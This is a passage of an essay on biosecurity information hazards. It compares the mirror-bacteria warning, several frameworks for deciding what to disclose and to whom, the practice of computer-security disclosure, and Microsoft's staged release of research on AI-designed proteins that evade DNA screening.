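The technical report on mirror bacteria acknowledges that drawing attention to a threat is not always wise, but gives two reasons for doing so in this case. First, well-meaning scientists were likely to create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody warned them, and an accident could do irreversible harm. Second, the work would require many skilled people and a large budget for years to come, so the warning gave attackers little they could use soon, while giving everyone else time to keep the remaining barriers in place.

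Church, by then one of the 38, was less reassuring about attackers. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes him as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. If Church is right, publication was riskier than the rationale suggests, although much of that risk would come from the earlier technical papers.

The public took little notice, but institutions responded. By April 2025, Zadeh reports, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for governance to prevent the creation of mirror life. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for regulation. According to The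 Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) still explained the basic idea for officials who might never have heard of it.

Publication also drew public objections. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and was unconvinced by an alarm raised so far in advance. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds mirror-image molecules, has warned that hasty bans could block useful medicines. The private reviewers had also looked for errors, but publication let critics with different interests challenge the reasoning.

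The blog post documents an example of what Crawford and colleagues complained about. Experts suppressed a warning about an idea that had been in print for thirty years, when the people most likely to cause the harm were scientists who did not know about the danger. One of them, Kate Adamala, had shared about $4 million in grants in 2019 to work towards mirror life. She was later the first author of the *Science* article, and told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk first. A public debate might have reached her sooner, but it is doubtful that one blog post would have started it, given how little came of the warnings in 1992 and 2010.

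The private work resembles what Lewis recommended. A few people took the concern to experts they could identify, won their support and published with enough authority that funders changed course. This took almost three years from the dinner with Relman. Leaving the blog post online probably would not have prevented any of it, though a lurid first version might have made some experts less willing to listen. The case was also unusually favourable to publication because hardly anyone could act on the information soon, so it is much weaker evidence about a hazard that an attacker could use now.

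Private consultation also missed some people with something to offer. In November 2026, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a proposal from researchers at the universities of Strathclyde and Durham to detect mirror life by the way light twists as it leaves a sample. The researchers have not yet tested the method, but they believe it is the first of its kind to be proposed. Their paper's first author was not among the 38, and people giving private warnings about a bacterium might not think to include experts in twisted light.

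## Rules for deciding what to share, and with whom

The LessWrong curator who promoted the essay thought it read "more like a taxonomy than a guide" and asked for a follow-up on which open discussions do more good than harm. Spiracular had already begun to address this in the comments by listing topics that suit open discussion and topics that don't.

The list of good topics includes vaccines, treatments that work against many viruses, detection and monitoring, sanitation, how to report laboratory hazards, the state of funding and talent in the field, and bunkers (with a question mark). The other list includes specific threats, ways of spreading disease, exploitable flaws in particular defences, and much of the related synthetic biology. Spiracular thought specialists might usefully discuss these among themselves.

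Spiracular allowed a partial exception: describing a flaw is more of a grey area when the same person supplies a comprehensive solution. A partial solution, or one that is hard to carry out, is not enough. The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria would arguably fail this strict test, since its main remedy was that nobody should build them, which depends on worldwide cooperation.

Several readers liked the lists but could not reconstruct the thinking behind them. Spiracular found it hard to explain, because these were old thoughts that had come to feel obvious, but later added a checklist. Slightly condensed, it asks:

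1. How large is the audience, to the nearest power of ten?
2. Does anything filter who is in it, and what are the extreme possibilities?
3. Does the information help attack or defence more, and by how much?
4. Does any one consideration swamp the others?
5. What is easy to miss, such as future technology, idea inoculation or people who hear the information second-hand?
6. How trustworthy is the resulting judgement? Is it better to sleep on it, withhold the information or ask someone first?

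### Basic facts and large audiences

The checklist came out of an exchange with a reader who had suggested adding basic facts to the list of good topics. Spiracular objected that basic facts might need more care than sophisticated ones, because more amateurs can understand them. If a fact carries a net risk and most of the audience doesn't already know it, a larger audience multiplies the risk.

Spiracular's example was the Rajneeshee poisoning. Spiracular would not press a button that told ten million random people about it, because knowing about it does little to protect anyone from food poisoning and there is probably at least one person among them who might copy it. By contrast, a basic fact about how a virus enters the body helps many people protect themselves and would hardly ever help an attacker. The reader replied that they had only meant basic facts about topics already on the good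 list, and agreed that "basic" does not mean "safe".

The essay itself tells the Rajneeshee story on a public website. This is consistent with Spiracular's argument, because a long essay on biosecurity has far fewer than ten million readers, and they are not a random sample.

A rough calculation shows how the argument works. Multiply the number of recipients by the chance that any one of them misuses the information, and then by the number of victims if that happens. All the figures here are invented:

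| Disclosure | Recipients | Chance that each misuses it | Victims per misuse | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fact, told to the public | 10,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 | 10 |
| Riskier fact, told to specialists | 50 | 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 5 |
| Riskier fact, with a higher estimate of the harm | 50 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000,000 | 50 |

With the lower estimate of harm, telling the public the mild fact is twice as bad as telling the specialists the riskier one. The public audience is 200,000 times larger, so telling the specialists is safer as long as their fact is less than 200,000 times as dangerous per recipient. With the higher estimate, their fact is a million times as dangerous, so telling the public the mild fact is safer. A tenfold increase in the chance of misuse would have the same effect. An author can roughly count the audience, but the result depends on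 guesses about the harm and the chance of misuse, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The risk of a leak could also determine which choice is worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the specialists' fact reaches the same ten million people, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being able and willing to use it. With the lower estimate of harm, this risk adds 10 expected victims to the original 5, which makes telling the specialists the worse choice.

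The table also leaves out benefits. If the mild fact helps one in 100,000 members of the public avoid an illness, it prevents 100 illnesses and causes 10. A larger audience increases both protection and danger, so audience size alone can't determine whether sharing is a good idea. That depends mainly on whether the information would help the people who receive it more with attack or with defence.

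### The principles of Lewis and colleagues

Lewis and colleagues had made a similar point in their paper on biotechnology. They argue that the right amount of disclosure depends on who might use the information as well as on what it is, so they reject the usual picture of a single scale from openness to secrecy. Openness can backfire even when the information looks harmless. They report that when countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that Western powers thought such weapons were useful and began developing its own.

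They suggest anticipating hazards before anyone does the work, asking how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. To anticipate a hazard, a researcher can ask how much the result would add to what is already widely available. A result is especially dangerous if it supplies the hardest missing piece of a harmful project or makes up for something attackers lack. Official lists of risky experiments are a useful prompt, but dangerous work can easily fall outside them.

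The second question depends on whether the likely attackers are few and capable, in which case they probably know the easy ideas already, or many and unskilled. It also depends on what they could do with the information, because discovering a hazard and exploiting it take different abilities. A weakness that any state laboratory would notice, and that only a state could exploit, is a fairly good candidate for open discussion, while one that an individual could exploit but would be unlikely to think of is a poor one.

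The mousepox case shows how hard the principles are to apply. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice published a paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so people worried that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccination too. The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Some critics thought the paper should never have been published, but experts also credited it with prompting work on drugs against smallpox.

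Two other scientists at the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. If they were right, the best time to decide was before the experiment, when the researchers could still have changed it without suppressing anything. Lewis and colleagues think the possible harm was much greater than with botulinum toxin H, and that the mousepox result gave attackers more of what they would need. They conclude that the case for publication may have to "clear a higher bar", but do not say whether it did.

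Like Lewis and colleagues, Spiracular asks which side the information helps, allows for future technology, and leaves room for telling some people and not others. But Spiracular's checklist is for someone who already has the information and is wondering whether to post it, while Lewis and colleagues' paper starts earlier, with scientists and funders who can still choose which experiments to do.

Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. Spiracular's checklist includes withholding, but also waiting a day or asking someone, which may resolve the uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues' rule is persuasive for hazards that could cause a pandemic, but less so where the worst case is limited, as in the botulinum case. They also say that information which clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable,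 and getting it may require showing the evidence to someone who can check it.

### A guide for discussion groups

Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) wrote *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* for newcomers who are already in the middle of a conversation, when neither set of rules is much use. This version of the guidance is for an introductory course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. It recommends the essay as further reading, particularly the section on the risks of secrecy. Lewis was among those who gave feedback on the draft.

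They advise groups not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm, to use well-known historical examples, and to concentrate on measures that work against many threats. They also advise anyone planning to act outside the group, for instance by publishing a blog post, to consult others first, which helps against the unilateralist's curse.

The most practical part is a list of things that seem safe to mention. A group can discuss that some DNA companies do not screen orders adequately, but should not compile a list of those companies. It can imagine a virus with a 99% fatality rate that spreads as easily as measles, as long as nobody speculates about the underlying biology. This would let many useful conversations continue, including most of those about protective equipment.

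When a discussion drifts towards something hazardous, they suggest interrupting, switching to a historical example, changing the subject without saying why, or raising it privately afterwards. Changing the subject quietly avoids the Streisand effect, but it also leaves the other people without a reason, which Crawford and colleagues complained about. Even so, a kind change of subject is easier to recover from than a cry of "infohazard".

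Bakerlee and Alexanian admit that such caution is "awful" for people's ability to think clearly together. They defend it partly by arguing that most biosecurity priorities do not depend on the details of speculative threats. One of them has also acknowledged that people they respect variously want more formal policies, think the guidance itself draws attention to hazards, or think it encourages too much secrecy. Another forum user noted that the guidance does not cover blogs, tweets or conversations with AI models.

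They argue for caution with the example of a hypothetical weapon design that accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years, and that will become widely known in ten years if nobody reveals it sooner. Revealing it now would lengthen the period of exposure by half, from 20 years to 30. On their assumptions, this would raise the total risk by a fortieth (2.5%), not by the 2.5 percentage points they say it could add. If the chance of catastrophe were 10%, revealing the design would raise it to 10.25%, which is still a large increase for one idea.

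The example leaves out any defence that people might build after a warning. Suppose that defenders need five years from the time they learn of the design, and that their work then halves the yearly risk. The table gives the total exposure over the 30 years, counting a year at half risk as half a year:

| What happens now | Attackers learn only from public discussion | Attackers already know |
|---|---|---|
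| Everyone stays silent for ten years | 12.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Someone publishes the design | 17.5 years | 17.5 years |
| Someone tells the defenders privately | 10 years | 17.5 years |

Silence is better than publication if attackers depend on public discussion, and worse if they already know. In both cases, telling defenders privately is at least as good as either option, which is a simple version of Lewis's argument. However, the table assumes that nobody leaks the design and that its holder can find people who can build the defence. A private message that reaches the wrong people is no better than silence.

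### The comparison with computer security

Software security researchers have worked with a similar compromise for years. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into biosecurity, described their usual practice in writing on the EA Forum. A researcher who finds a flaw may give the company time to fix it, perhaps 90 days, before publishing the details so that others can learn to find similar flaws. Researchers also break into systems to find out what needs fixing. Kaufman thought this culture had been very good for computer security but would be bad for biosecurity.

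When someone finds a flaw in software, the company can fix it, and users can usually protect themselves fairly cheaply. The human immune system can't be updated like software, so a specific remedy may take years, a general one may not exist, and protecting people in the meantime could be extremely expensive. Kaufman thought the level of caution he saw in biosecurity was about right, though he regretted the need for it because open discussion would make it easier to set priorities.

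His argument applies best to weaknesses in bodies, and less well to weaknesses in the systems people build to protect them. DNA companies, for example, can update the software they use to check orders for dangerous sequences. But the software needs a list of sequences to look for, and publishing a list of the most worrying ones could help an attacker. SecureDNA, which came up in the discussion under Kaufman's post, uses cryptography to check an order without sending the company the list of hazards or sending anyone else a readable copy of the order.

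### Examples of selective disclosure

Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the discussion guidance, asked EA Forum readers for cases in which scientists had successfully shared information about a hazard with only selected people. She knew of many failures, including the attempt to restrict the H5N1 papers, but only two successes, both from Christian Enemark's book *Biosecurity Dilemmas*.

One was botulinum toxin H, where the authors withheld the sequence but, as Alexanian noted, may have been wrong to do so. The other dates from soon after the anthrax letters of 2001. Harold Garner's research team had thought of a way to trace a dangerous microbe back to its laboratory, but Garner worried that publishing it would help people evade detection. The team described the idea in a paper for some government agencies and did not distribute it widely. Alexanian did not know whether the agencies ever used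 it. She wrote of "selective" rather than "responsible" disclosure because keeping information within a small group does not show that the group did anything useful with it.

Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and well-kept secrets are unlikely to appear in books. Alexanian also quoted a former commander of a US Army laboratory, who recalled that in the 1990s its scientists had accidentally created a virus resistant to a potential treatment. They destroyed the experiment and did not publish, and nobody knows how many other laboratories have done the same.

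### The staged release of research on DNA screening

A more recent case is much better documented. In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They found that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that DNA companies' screening software would miss. Horvitz recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that they took the problem to DNA companies and quietly shared their paper with a few trusted contacts, including some in government.

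According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the partners worked confidentially for ten months on ways to test and repair the software and delayed public disclosure until the repairs were in place and widely adopted. They also consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish. Some urged restraint, while some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and build on the work. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Its summary, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues in *The Paraphrase Project* (2025), describes the weakness in general terms and reports that the repairs greatly improved detection.

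The more sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Researchers who want access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and approved users sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk subsides, and another organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes.

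This partly fills the gap between publishing and classifying that David Relman saw in the H5N1 dispute. It also improves on the botulinum case, because the people who made the discovery do not decide alone who may check it. The separation is incomplete, since Alexanian co-wrote the paper and is the technical lead at IBBIS. A good test will be whether the committee gives access to a qualified scientist who thinks the paper is wrong.

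The case suited the methods of computer security because there was software to repair and the companies that used it were easy to find. More than 40 companies and organisations already belonged to a consortium for sharing good screening practice, and its chair, James Diggans, joined the project. Alexanian also pointed out on the Microsoft Research podcast that a biological design cannot hurt anyone until someone physically makes it, which gives defenders a point at which to stop it. Defenders would have few of these advantages in dealing with a newly discovered weakness in human immunity.

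Even here, the repair did not reach everyone. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* described most DNA screening as still voluntary and unevenly applied, with no universal requirement to screen every order to the same standard. Better software cannot catch an order that a company never screens. The delay protected customers of the companies that took part, but anyone who read the paper could look for one that had not.
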